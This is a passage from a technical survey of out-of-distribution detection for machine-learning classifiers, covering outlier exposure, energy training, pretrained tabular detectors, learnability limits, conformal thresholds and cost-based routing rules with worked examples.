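The explanation is also disputed. Nalisnick and colleagues mention a 2019 study by Choi and colleagues that considered typicality but did not find it crucial. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) points out that it is hard to define a typical set with the same properties outside simple cases, such as data with independent components. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent. The coin example shows that an outcome can have high likelihood without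 being ordinary, but it does not show that this happened with the house numbers.

Lu and colleagues describe a newer method that also estimates the local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the generative model's images can vary around the input. A region can have high density but contain very little probability if it is thin enough. The method therefore accepts an input only if its density is high and the region around it contains a meaningful amount of probability.

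### Training with sample outliers

Developers can also train a classifier on examples of what it should not recognise. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, do this with a large, varied collection of images or text from other sources. Outlier exposure relies on the model to generalise from these examples to other outliers. For a classifier with K labels, the training loss is

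$$L=L_{\text{in}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{N_{\text{out}}}\sum_{i=1}^{N_{\text{out}}}\left(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(\tilde x_i)\right)$$

Here $L_{\text{in}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss on ordinary examples, $\tilde x_i$ is a sample outlier and λ sets the weight of the second term. That term is lowest when each of the K labels gets probability 1/K. With ten labels, it is 2.3 for an even spread and 6.1 if one label gets 99% and the others share the rest equally. After training, the confidence score is calculated as before and needs no extra compute.

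Liu and colleagues instead train the energy directly. Their extra loss penalises ordinary inputs whose energy is above one margin, $m_{\text{in}}$, and sample outliers whose energy is below a higher margin, $m_{\text{out}}$:

$$L_{\text{energy}}=\overline{\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2}+\overline{\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(\tilde x))^2}$$

The bars stand for averages. With margins of −23 and −5, for example, an outlier with an energy of −7.11 would incur a penalty of 4.5, which would fall to zero once training raised its energy to −5. This training explicitly pushes the energy higher on outliers than on ordinary inputs, which training on the labels alone does not do.

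Liu and colleagues tested outlier exposure and energy training on CIFAR-10. They drew sample outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images after removing pictures that were also in the CIFAR collections. The average FPR@95 was 8.5% for outlier exposure and 3.3% for energy training, compared with 33% for the energy score without such training.

A classifier can also have a label for "none of these", with that label's probability used as the outlier score. In the bell-curve example, suppose a third of the training examples are outliers spread evenly between −20 and 20. The ideal classifier then gives "none of these" a probability of 5% at x = 1 and almost 100% at x = 10. But if the second number is ordinary in all the training outliers, the classifier can still ignore it and give (1, 100) the same 5%.

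The choice of sample outliers therefore matters a great deal. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) found that random photographs were not very informative for detecting defects in manufactured products. A scratched screw looks more like an intact screw than like a holiday photograph, so a model can learn to reject the photograph without learning anything about scratches. More generally, the method has trouble when the anomalies are subtle or the ordinary data are highly diverse.

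Developers without suitable outlier examples can generate them. According to Lu and colleagues, a method called VOS samples artificial outliers from sparse regions of the feature space. These outliers lie closer to the ordinary data than random photographs do, but because they are made of the network's own features, they cannot represent anything the network has already discarded.

### Detectors pretrained for tables

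Tables of payments or sensor readings often have no labels, so there may be no classifier whose outputs or features a detector could use. Several recent detectors are instead trained in advance on artificial tables to find outliers. Zhou and Akoglu (2026), in *When Less Compute Is More*, trace this approach to FoMo-0D, a transformer trained on tables drawn from mixtures of bell curves. Some rows in those tables were outliers with extreme values in only a few columns, much like (1, 100). Later detectors, such as OUTFORMER, TACTIC and ICLAD, learned from more varied tables.

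To use such a detector, a developer gives it a set of unlabelled rows, called the context, together with the new rows. It returns an estimate of

$$p(\text{outlier}\mid x,\ \text{context})$$

for each new row in a single run, without any training on the developer's own data. This assumes that real outliers resemble the artificial ones. The detector must also process the context, so the running cost grows with the size of the table.

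Zhou and Akoglu tested three of these detectors on 690 datasets with real anomalies, such as system faults and malware. With ordinary rows as context, the average AUROC was 0.74 for OUTFORMER and TACTIC and 0.77 for ICLAD. But real tables often contain unnoticed outliers. When the context contained about the same share of outliers as the original data, OUTFORMER's AUROC fell to 0.58.

When Zhou and Akoglu added a near-copy of an outlier to the context, the outlier became harder to detect, seemingly because the copy's influence on the outlier's score increased from layer to layer. Stopping at an earlier layer can therefore improve detection, but the best layer differs from one dataset to another.

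ROUT is a small additional network that decides how many of OUTFORMER's layers to run and which layer's scores to return. It raised OUTFORMER's average AUROC on the 690 datasets from 0.740 to 0.761 with a clean context and from 0.580 to 0.617 with a contaminated one. It also cut the running time with a clean context from 111 to 69 seconds. Always picking the best layer would have given an AUROC of 0.802 with a clean context, but that requires knowing which rows are outliers. ROUT recovers some of the AUROC lost to contamination, but OUTFORMER still scored much higher with a clean context, even without ROUT.

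### Rare paths through a network

A detector can also check whether a classifier's inner layers process an input in a familiar way. *Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) summarises the activity of each chosen layer with six statistics, including the mean, maximum and variance. It sorts the training examples into clusters at each layer, and an input's path is the list of clusters it falls into. For example, 2→5→1 means cluster 2 in the first chosen layer, 5 in the next and 1 in the last. If the input's activity in a layer fits its cluster poorly, the path records −1 for that layer.

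The detector then looks up how common the path was in training:

$$r(x)=\frac{\text{number of training examples with the same path as }x}{\text{number of training examples}}$$

The detector flags an input if r(x) is below a chosen limit. An input can therefore look normal in each layer and still be flagged for an unusual combination across layers. The detector stores only the clusters and a table of path frequencies, so it needs much less memory than a nearest-neighbour method.

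Kroeger and Bindschaedler tested the method on classifiers of faces, house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs. Its average AUROC over seven sets of outliers was 0.97 for each classifier, compared with 0.85, 0.96 and 0.72 for the confidence score. These results are promising but probably make the method look better than it is. The researchers chose the number of clusters using a collection of random images that was also one of the seven test sets. They also compared the method only with confidence and two other older detectors, leaving out energy and Mahalanobis distance.

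The method may also be harder to use on larger networks, where many ordinary inputs can take rare paths. Kroeger and Bindschaedler found 28,712 different paths in a separate experiment with a large ImageNet classifier and a simpler form of clustering. The 1,000 most common paths covered only 47% of the images, all of them ordinary inputs.

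## How well detectors work and why they miss outliers

A detector's performance depends heavily on the classifier it works with and the kind of outlier it encounters. Krumpl and colleagues measured both effects by running their 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, which had the same architecture and were all trained on ImageNet, but each with a different procedure. They used eight sets of outliers. Two contained near outliers, which resemble the ImageNet categories without belonging to any of them, and three contained far outliers, such as close-ups of textures. The other three contained handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, and artificial images that imitate faults such as a broken sensor.

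### Higher accuracy, more missed outliers

Averaged over all the detectors and outlier sets, AUROC rose with classifier accuracy up to the standard ResNet-50, which labels 76.19% of ImageNet test photographs correctly, and declined slightly above that. This only partly matches the common assumption among researchers that a more accurate classifier also makes outliers easier to detect. Most of the models less accurate than the ResNet-50 came from adversarial training, which makes a classifier harder to fool but lowers its accuracy.

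The decline is weak (a rank correlation of −0.08), and the spread around it matters more. Two models with accuracies between 77% and 78% had average AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.90. The most accurate model, at 80.92%, had an average AUROC of only 0.74.

The table shows how newer training methods affect two detectors. The outliers are nature photographs from the iNaturalist collection, and the last two columns give the share that each detector missed (FPR@95).

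| Training method | Accuracy | Missed by the largest-logit score | Missed by ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2% | 31% | 17% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 58% | 40% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 71% | 59% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 78% | 89% |

MixUp blends pairs of training photographs and their labels, while CutMix pastes a piece of one photograph into another. The TorchVision 2 training recipe combines both with several other techniques. All three make the network's features smaller and less varied, so the largest logits for ordinary photographs overlap more with those for outliers. The detection performance of ReAct, which clips large features, drops the most because these training methods change the pattern of features it relies on.

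No detector was best in every case. SCALE, which rescales features before computing an output score, had the best average rank, 5.15 out of 21, but its results varied widely between classifiers. GRAM, which checks whether the features in several layers vary together as they did in training, varied less. Its AUROC was on average only 1.7 percentage points lower with other classifiers than with the standard model.

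The kind of outlier explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, the pairing of detector and classifier explained 21%, and the choice of detector alone explained 7%. A published ranking of detectors is therefore a poor guide for a developer whose classifier was trained with a different procedure. The results may be somewhat optimistic, because Krumpl and colleagues tuned the detectors' settings on a validation set that included outliers, and a developer may not have such a set.

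### Near and far outliers

Most detectors in that study did worst on near outliers, but results on digits, clothing and artificial faults often varied more from one classifier to another. Even very strange inputs are therefore not always easy to detect.

Balachandran (2026) reports in *Decodable but Not Detectable* that the Mahalanobis score detected some outliers much better than others. With a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, it separated house numbers from ordinary inputs with an AUROC of 0.999. With document classifiers that were each trained without one type of document, the AUROC for the missing type was 0.94 for memos, 0.91 for forms, 0.88 for résumés and 0.86 for scientific papers. The score did worst with a classifier of newsgroup posts trained without the group on Mac hardware, where its AUROC was 0.51, about the same as guessing.

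Li and colleagues tested the confidence score on 14 ImageNet models. For a ResNet-50, the score missed 66% of texture images and 77% of images in ImageNet-OOD, a set of near outliers. It missed 66.5% on average across all the models and three outlier sets. The largest logit, the energy and the entropy of the probabilities also missed more than 60% on average.

Li and colleagues report that the largest-logit score missed 70% of iNaturalist outliers with a ResNet-50, while Krumpl and colleagues report 31% with a standard ResNet-50. Neither group discusses the difference. The training method could explain it, since the miss rates in the table above span a similar range with one architecture, but the two groups may also have used different versions of the outlier set.

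### Why a classifier may lack the information

Li and colleagues argue that these failures come from what a classifier learns, so a better scoring formula can't remove them. Training doesn't make a classifier keep information that doesn't help separate its labels, even if that information would reveal an outlier.

Feature scores measure whether an input's features are unusual, which helps only if the network has learned features that differ between ordinary inputs and outliers. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to label photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the ordinary photographs with an AUROC of just 0.537. A network can tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning how cats differ from dogs, and the dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats'.

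Even if some features separate the outliers from ordinary inputs, the detector has to rely on the right ones. The weights in the Mahalanobis score come only from ordinary inputs, so they do not reflect where the outliers will differ. When Li and colleagues used the outliers themselves to help choose a smaller set of directions, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions that helped detect one set of outliers made detection worse for others, so a developer can't choose them in advance without knowing what the outliers will look like.

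Balachandran found a similar gap with a detector that switches off some of a network's attention heads and measures how the output changes. On the posts about Mac hardware, a distance score computed from these measurements had an AUROC of 0.60. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both groups reached 0.88 with the same measurements. The measurements therefore contained much of the information needed to separate the two groups, but the detector could not use it without examples of the outliers.

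Output scores measure doubt about which label is right, so a detector that uses them can mistake ordinary inputs for outliers and miss real outliers. A classifier has good reason to be unsure about ordinary ImageNet photographs that show objects from several categories, and output scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. ImageNet models were also as confident on pictures of striped textures as on ordinary photographs.

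Krumpl and colleagues' results support this part of the argument. The confidence score separated outliers from ordinary photographs with an AUROC of 0.91 when the classifier had labelled the photographs correctly, but only 0.68 when it had mislabelled them, so the score partly measured how difficult a photograph was rather than whether it was an outlier. GRAM, which also uses earlier layers, scored 0.90 in both cases. This qualifies the argument, because Li and colleagues mainly examined outputs and last-layer features.

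Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of both ordinary inputs and outliers to estimate how much information is missing from the features. Even with features from ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 percentage points below perfect. They call this shortfall irreducible for any detector that uses those features, but the experiment shows this only for linear rules, since a more flexible classifier might separate some of the remaining cases. Existing detectors performed much worse than the linear classifier, and much of that gap came from using irrelevant features.

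### Remedies and their side effects

Several remedies improve some results without giving a classifier the information it lacks. For example, combining a feature score with an output score helped on textures but gave no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or iNaturalist. An outlier with the same features as an ordinary input also has the same logits, so neither score can tell the two apart.

Detectors that measure disagreement between models can get worse with more training data. The added data leaves less doubt about which model is right, so the models agree more, but outliers do not become any rarer. Li and colleagues showed this with a Bayesian last layer trained to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training examples, it became worse at detecting outliers, and its performance approached that of a single network.

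Li and colleagues also tested a "none of these" label by training a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the sample outliers. The network recognised bottles and cans as outliers but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups.

Outlier exposure can make a model worse at inputs it should handle. Training a model to be unsure about a wide range of unfamiliar pictures can also make it unsure about familiar things in unusual conditions, such as a cat in fog. Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and another with sample outliers. The second was better at detecting most unseen classes, though not handwritten digits. But it was less accurate than the first on ordinary photographs, and its accuracy was more than 10% lower under covariate shift, which included corrupted photographs and pictures of the same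 categories from other collections.

A generative model avoids the classifier's features, but a low density is still not the same as a high probability of being an outlier. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is an outlier are

$$\frac{p(\text{outlier}\mid x)}{p(\text{ordinary}\mid x)}=\frac{p(x\mid\text{outlier})}{p(x\mid\text{ordinary})}\cdot\frac{p(\text{outlier})}{p(\text{ordinary})}$$

A better model of the ordinary data can be a worse outlier detector, because such a model estimates only the denominator of the first fraction. Suppose ordinary values follow a bell curve centred on 0, outliers follow one centred on 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ordinary values gives −2 and 2 the same outlier score, although 2 is far more likely to be an outlier. The model's AUROC is 0.86. If its curve is centred far to the left instead, it fits the ordinary values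 badly, but it ranks larger values as more unusual and reaches 0.92.

### Missing familiar features

In *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (2022), Dietterich and Guyer proposed that detectors based on a classifier's logits respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. This would explain both the detectors' successes and their failures. A house number, for example, has few features of animals or vehicles, so its logits tend to be low.

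This also predicts when such a detector will fail. If a photograph shows a cat next to a kind of machine that was not in the classifier's training data, the cat's familiar features produce a high logit for "cat", and the detector accepts the photograph despite the machine. This may not matter in a program that sorts pet photographs, but it could be dangerous in a car that recognises the road and the other vehicles and misses the object lying in front of it.

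The hypothesis fits Kang and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar inputs usually produced smaller features. It also fits the dogs that looked like cats to the network, since they had the familiar features without being a familiar animal. But it mainly applies to detectors that use logits. A detector that compares an input with a good model of the ordinary data could in principle detect something new, provided its features capture the difference.

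Familiarity is still a useful signal. Far outliers often lack nearly all the familiar features, which helps explain the AUROC of 0.999 for house numbers. Whether it is worth using a score that catches a third of outliers and flags 5% of ordinary inputs depends on what else protects the system.

Larger models pretrained on more varied data learn more features, so they are more likely to detect that something is missing or different. The confidence score missed 56% of ImageNet-OOD and 48% of textures with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, compared with 77% and 66% with the ResNet-50. Li and colleagues agree that larger models and more pretraining generally help, but found that the missing information for near outliers shrinks very slowly with scale.

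### When the test set is wrong

Some reported failures come from the benchmark. Balachandran tested the attention-head detector on Tobacco, a collection of documents sorted by type, with memos as the supposed outliers. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, meaning it usually ranked memos as *more* ordinary than new examples of the ordinary documents.

The detector was right to treat memos as ordinary, because the classifier had been trained to recognize them and the detector's reference examples included them. After Balachandran removed the memos from both sets and retrained the classifier, the AUROC for memos rose to 0.911, and that of the Mahalanobis score rose from 0.555 to 0.937. A simpler check supported this explanation. When Balachandran kept the original classifier and replaced the memos with advertisements, which were not in its training data, the AUROC was 0.936.

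Balachandran turned the error into a check for other benchmarks. The check flags a class if a linear classifier trained on labelled examples separates it almost perfectly from the ordinary data, but the best unsupervised detector has an AUROC below 0.65. It caught 18 of 20 deliberate errors and wrongly flagged one of 32 correct test sets. These results are encouraging, but all 52 tests used the same four trained networks, so the tests are not independent.

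Among 24 standard pairs of image datasets, the rule flagged only one, in which CIFAR-100 was the training data and CIFAR-10 supplied the outliers. Balachandran attributes this to how similar the two datasets are. This mistake therefore seems uncommon in standard image benchmarks. It is easier to make when researchers build a test of near outliers by splitting a single dataset.

Benchmarks can also mislabel ordinary images as outliers. Balachandran cites a 2023 study by Bitterwolf and colleagues, which found that in some widely used outlier sets for ImageNet, more than half the images showed objects from ImageNet's own categories. A detector that correctly accepts one of these images, such as a photograph of a dog breed that ImageNet includes, gets a worse score.

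Pretraining can help a model detect outliers that appear in the pretraining data. ImageNet-OOD consists of pictures from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that many developers use for pretraining. Li and colleagues found that models pretrained on ImageNet-21K had much higher AUROCs on ImageNet-OOD than other models with nearly the same accuracy. The improvement will probably be smaller for outliers that are also missing from the pretraining data.

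### Whether detection can be learned at all

Better benchmarks and features would still leave a mathematical question: can a detector learn to recognise outliers from ordinary examples alone? In the usual formulation, a share α of future inputs are outliers, and the detector's risk is

$$R=(1-\alpha)\,P(\text{false alarm}\mid\text{ordinary})+\alpha\,P(\text{missed}\mid\text{outlier})$$

The detector is trained on ordinary inputs but no outliers. Detection is learnable if some algorithm can, with high probability, bring the risk as close as we like to the lowest possible value for every pair of ordinary and outlier distributions under consideration.

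If the distributions of ordinary inputs and outliers overlap, no detector can be perfect. Suppose ordinary values are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and outliers between 1 and 3. Half of each group lies between 1 and 2, and a value of 1.5 is equally likely in both. If the groups are equally common, any rule, even one based on the exact distributions, will be wrong for at least 25% of inputs.

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang and colleagues, 2022) showed that detection can be impossible to learn even under fairly strict assumptions. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. It proved that learning can still be impossible when ordinary inputs and outliers don't overlap, even if the algorithm may collect as many ordinary examples as it needs before stopping.

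Detecting outliers is difficult because any finite set of examples leaves gaps. If the ordinary examples are 0.2, 0.9 and 1.4, a new value of 1.1 might be ordinary or belong to a narrow band of outliers between 0.9 and 1.4. More examples make the gaps smaller, but the outliers may lie in even narrower bands. Without further assumptions, the algorithm cannot determine when it has enough examples.

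A minimum distance between the two groups solves this problem. If every outlier is more than a known distance τ from every ordinary input, a detector can accept x when

$$\min_i \lVert x-x_i\rVert\le\tau$$

where the $x_i$ are the ordinary examples. This is a nearest-neighbour score with τ as the threshold. It never misses an outlier, because no outlier can be that close to an ordinary example. At first it will produce many false alarms, but they become rarer as the examples fill in the regions where ordinary inputs occur.

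Garov and Chaudhuri worked out several such cases. In the table, "fixed number" means a developer can know in advance how many examples will be enough for any distribution that meets the assumptions.

| Assumption | Learnable? | With a fixed number of examples? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Not in general | No |
| A gap wider than τ | Yes | Yes, if the region of ordinary inputs has a known maximum size |
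| No overlap, and one of the two densities changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
| No overlap, and the region of ordinary inputs is convex | Not with two or more input dimensions | No |
| The same, and the ordinary inputs have a density | Yes | No, even if the region has a known maximum size |

These results are more hopeful than the earlier ones, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data often have such helpful properties. But a developer can rarely check the assumptions without seeing the outliers. A detector can also need an enormous number of examples. If an input has ten numbers between 0 and 1, dividing each range into ten steps gives ten billion cells to cover, and a small photograph has thousands of numbers.

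The gap also has to exist in the space where the detector measures distance. People can tell dogs from cats in photographs, but the two overlapped in the features of the network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Measuring distance in feature space greatly reduces the number of dimensions, but it can remove the gap that makes detection learnable.

### Inputs chosen by an adversary

An adversary makes detection harder by searching for inputs that the detector accepts. Tramèr showed in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022) that a robust detector of altered pictures would imply a robust classifier, and it is difficult to build a classifier that labels such pictures correctly.

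Suppose a system accepts an original cat photograph and labels it correctly. For every altered version within a distance of 2r, it either returns "cat" or flags the picture. If an adversary changes the photograph by at most r, a new classifier could search all the pictures within r of the altered one until it finds one that the system accepts, then return the system's label for that picture. The search must succeed because the original photograph is within range. Any picture it finds is within 2r of the original, so the label must be "cat".

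This classifier is robust to changes of up to r, half the distance the detector could handle. The search would take far too long to be practical, which is one reason for the "nearly" in the title. Still, anyone who claims to have a very robust detector is also claiming that a very robust classifier exists, which researchers have found hard to build.

The proof covers small changes to ordinary inputs. An adversary who starts with an outlier has more freedom, because the picture does not have to keep looking like an ordinary input, such as a cat. Hein and colleagues, for example, used altered noise in their tests.

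## Setting the threshold and deciding what to route

Developers rarely have realistic outliers for tuning the threshold, so they usually set it using only a calibration set. The system flags a new input if very few calibration examples have an outlier score at least as high.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analysed a precise version of this method. If the n calibration examples have the scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$, the conformal p-value of a new input x is

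$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i: s_i\ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

where # means "the number of". The system flags x if p(x) is no higher than a chosen level α, such as 1%.

Flagging inputs at the 1% level requires at least 99 calibration examples, and flagging at 0.1% requires at least 999. With 99 examples, an input that scores higher than all of them has a p-value of 1/100, so the system flags it. If even one calibration example scores as high as the input, the p-value is at least 2/100 and the input passes. With 98 examples, the lowest possible p-value is 1/99, slightly above 1%, so the system would never flag anything. With 999 examples and a 1% level, the threshold is the tenth-highest calibration score.

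The method works because an ordinary input is drawn from the same source as the calibration examples. Each of the 100 scores is equally likely to be the highest, so an ordinary input has a 1% chance of scoring highest. This is true of any detector, good or bad, as long as developers did not train it on the calibration examples.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed outliers. A detector that scored inputs at random would still meet it, flagging 1% of ordinary inputs and 1% of outliers. No outlier enters the calculation, so the p-value cannot show how many outliers will go unflagged.

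The limit on false alarms also no longer holds if the ordinary inputs change. After a hospital replaces its scanner, for example, far more than 1% of its ordinary scans may score above the old threshold. *ConfHit* (2026) mentions extensions of the method for covariate shift, but to use them a developer has to know or estimate how the inputs have changed.

Even if nothing changes, the 1% is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have collected. For one particular set, the actual false-alarm rate follows a beta distribution:

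$$\text{false-alarm rate}\sim\text{Beta}(\ell,\ n+1-\ell),\qquad \ell=\lfloor (n+1)\alpha\rfloor$$

With 99 examples and a level of 1%, about one developer in seven would get an actual rate above 2%, and one in twenty would get a rate above 3%. With 1,600 examples, the chance of exceeding even 1.5% is about 3%. The relative spread of the actual rate is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, so a stricter level needs more examples to be equally reliable.

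Bates and colleagues also devised a correction for developers who want assurance about their own calibration set. It raises the p-values so that the limit holds for at least, say, 90% of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration examples, a p-value of 2.5% becomes about 3.8%, and the lowest possible p-value rises from 0.1% to about 0.46%. Because the p-values are higher, the detector catches fewer outliers.

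### When outliers are rare

When outliers are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose a system receives 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are outliers. The detector accepts 95% of ordinary inputs and catches 80% of outliers, which is better than many detectors do on near outliers. It flags 80 outliers and 4,995 ordinary inputs, so only 1.6% of the 5,075 flagged inputs are outliers. It misses the other 20 outliers.

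Catching every outlier would raise that share only to 2%, because ordinary inputs are so numerous. To raise it substantially, the developer has to reduce the false-alarm rate, but raising the threshold to do so means missing more outliers. The lower catch rates in this table are invented but show the usual pattern.

| False-alarm rate | Outliers caught | False alarms | Share of flagged inputs that are outliers | Outliers missed |
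|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% | 20 |
| 1% | 60 | 999 | 5.7% | 40 |
| 0.1% | 40 | 100 | 29% | 60 |

Raising the setting from 0.1% to 1% adds about 45 false alarms for each additional outlier caught, and raising it from 1% to 5% adds about 200 for each. The strictest setting produces the list with the smallest share of false alarms, but it would be a poor choice if a missed outlier did as much damage as a thousand unnecessary checks.

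A developer can also limit the share of false alarms among the flagged inputs. Bates and colleagues give the example of a bank that has to review each suspicious transaction and perhaps call the customer. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of a batch of m inputs from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the first k inputs. With α = 10%, on average no more than 10% of the flagged inputs are ordinary.

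All the p-values depend on the same calibration set, which can invalidate procedures of this kind. Bates and colleagues proved that Benjamini–Hochberg still works. Fisher's method, which combines the p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers, gives too many false alarms. In large samples with three new inputs for every calibration example, its false-alarm rate is 20.5% instead of the intended 5%.

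The procedure needs a very large calibration set when outliers are this rare. To flag 40 of the 100,000 inputs at α = 10%, the 40th p-value must be at most 0.00004, which requires at least 24,999 calibration examples. With only 999 examples, the procedure would almost certainly flag nothing. It also needs the whole batch before it can flag anything, so it suits a nightly review of payments better than decisions in a moving car.

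### Weighing a mistake against the fallback

Developers can also compare costs for each input separately. Let e(x) be the chance that the model's answer to x is wrong, C the cost of a wrong answer and c the cost of the fallback. Answering costs e(x)C on average and routing costs c, so the cheaper choice is to route when

$$e(x)\,C>c$$

Chow's rule, described in a 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections, is to route an input when the expected cost of a mistake exceeds the cost of a check. If a mistake costs \$50 and a check costs \$5, the system should route any input with more than a 10% chance of error. For a classifier with accurate probabilities, that means any input with a confidence below 90%.

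The rule fails on outliers when the estimate of e(x) comes from the overconfident model. In the example with two bell curves, the classifier's confidence at x = 10 implies an error chance of about 2 in a billion. A mistake would have to be about 485 million times as bad as using the fallback for the system to route that input.

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, proved that for any confidence threshold, there are cases in which it gives a different decision from the best possible rule. Suppose a cat-dog classifier also receives pictures of foxes. Given what one picture shows, the true chances are 9% cat, 1% dog and 90% fox. The classifier has no label for foxes, so it rescales the cat and dog chances to total 100% and returns "cat" with 90% confidence. For another picture, the true chances are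 45% cat, 45% dog and 10% fox, and its confidence is only 50%. A confidence threshold of 80% would accept the picture that probably shows a fox and route the one that probably shows a cat or a dog.

### One rule for errors and outliers

Selective classification with OOD detection handles likely mistakes and likely outliers in a single decision. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best rule for the ideal case where the developer knows the distributions of both ordinary inputs and outliers. Narasimhan and colleagues reached essentially the same rule.

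Let π be the share of outliers among all inputs and M the cost of answering an outlier. If the fallback costs c for every input, the two choices at x have these costs, each weighted by how often ordinary inputs and outliers occur there:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{answer:}\quad & (1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)\,e(x)\,C+\pi\,p_{\text{out}}(x)\,M\\
\text{route:}\quad & (1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)\,c+\pi\,p_{\text{out}}(x)\,c
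\end{aligned}$$

Here e(x) is the chance of error if x is ordinary. Subtracting the outlier part of the routing cost from both lines and dividing by $(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)$ shows that routing is cheaper when

$$e(x)\,C+(M-c)\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}>c$$

Without outliers, π is 0 and the rule reduces to Chow's rule. The added term grows where outliers are common relative to ordinary inputs, regardless of the classifier's confidence.

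In the bell-curve example, suppose one input in 1,000 is an outlier, and the outliers again follow the wide curve with a standard deviation of 10. A wrong answer costs \$50, any answer to an outlier counts as wrong, and the fallback costs \$5.

| Input | Error term | Outlier term | Chow's rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0, halfway between the classes | \$25.00 | \$0.01 | Route | Route |
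| x = 2 | \$0.90 | \$0.01 | Answer | Answer |
| x = 5 | \$0.002 | \$23.70 | Answer | Route |

The decision at x = 5 depends on how common outliers are. If only one input in 100,000 were an outlier, the outlier term would fall to about \$0.24 and the system should answer.

The detector that best separates outliers from ordinary inputs can therefore still be a poor basis for routing. Franc and colleagues showed this in a simulation with known distributions, where every rule had to accept at least 70% of ordinary inputs and at most 20% of outliers. The density ratio alone had the highest AUROC, 0.88, but the classifier mislabelled 15.7% of the accepted ordinary inputs. A fixed mix of the density ratio and the chance of error had an AUROC of 0.86 but reduced those errors to 14.3%. Choosing the best mix for these requirements reduced them to 13.3%. The chance of error alone could not meet the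 limit on outliers.

The gains on photographs were much smaller. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, the error rate among accepted ordinary photographs was 0.652% when confidence was combined with a nearest-neighbour score, compared with 0.665% for the nearest-neighbour score alone. If the test used CIFAR-10's usual 10,000 photographs and accepted 80% of them, the difference is about one photograph.

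In practice, a developer knows neither π nor the outlier density. Narasimhan and colleagues replaced the unknown ratio with an existing outlier score, and the results depended heavily on which score they chose. They measured the average loss on accepted inputs across all possible routing rates. With CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data and house numbers as the outliers, one version of their rule had a loss of 0.204, compared with 0.318 for confidence alone. With textures as the outliers, the same version did worse than confidence, with a loss of 0.461 compared with 0.350. A version that used another outlier score beat confidence on both, with losses of 0.223 on house numbers and 0.241 on textures. Half of the test inputs were outliers, a far higher share than most systems encounter.

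A version trained on unlabelled inputs like those a system collects in use, including some outliers, was often the best when the test had the same kind of outlier. When the test outliers were of another kind, the versions that had used no outliers often did better.

### Two thresholds

A simpler approach is to set separate thresholds for confidence and the outlier score and accept an input only if it passes both. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested this using the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of ordinary inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, pairing confidence with the outlier score that worked best with it raised F1 from 57.0 to 59.2 on far outliers, but only from 67.4 to 67.7 on near ones.

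Even those gains are optimistic, because the F1 scores use the thresholds that work best on the test data. With thresholds chosen this way, two can never do worse than one, because a developer can set the second so low that it has no effect.

Li, Sha and colleagues therefore also chose the thresholds in advance, using CIFAR-10 photographs as the outliers, and then tested them on handwritten digits. The pair of thresholds reached an F1 score of 26.0, compared with 24.4 for confidence alone, but the best thresholds for the digits would have reached 31.9. Tuning on the wrong outliers had set the confidence threshold at 0.927, when the best value for the digits was 0.371, so the system rejected many good answers. A threshold set from ordinary data avoids this mistake because it doesn't depend on a guess about the outliers, though it also can't benefit from a good one.

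### When the fallback can be wrong too

Chow's rule gives the fallback a fixed cost, but a doctor who takes over a difficult scan may also misread it. Learning to defer adds that risk to the comparison. The system passes an input to an expert, who may be a person or another model, when

$$e_{\text{model}}(x)\,C>e_{\text{expert}}(x)\,C+c$$

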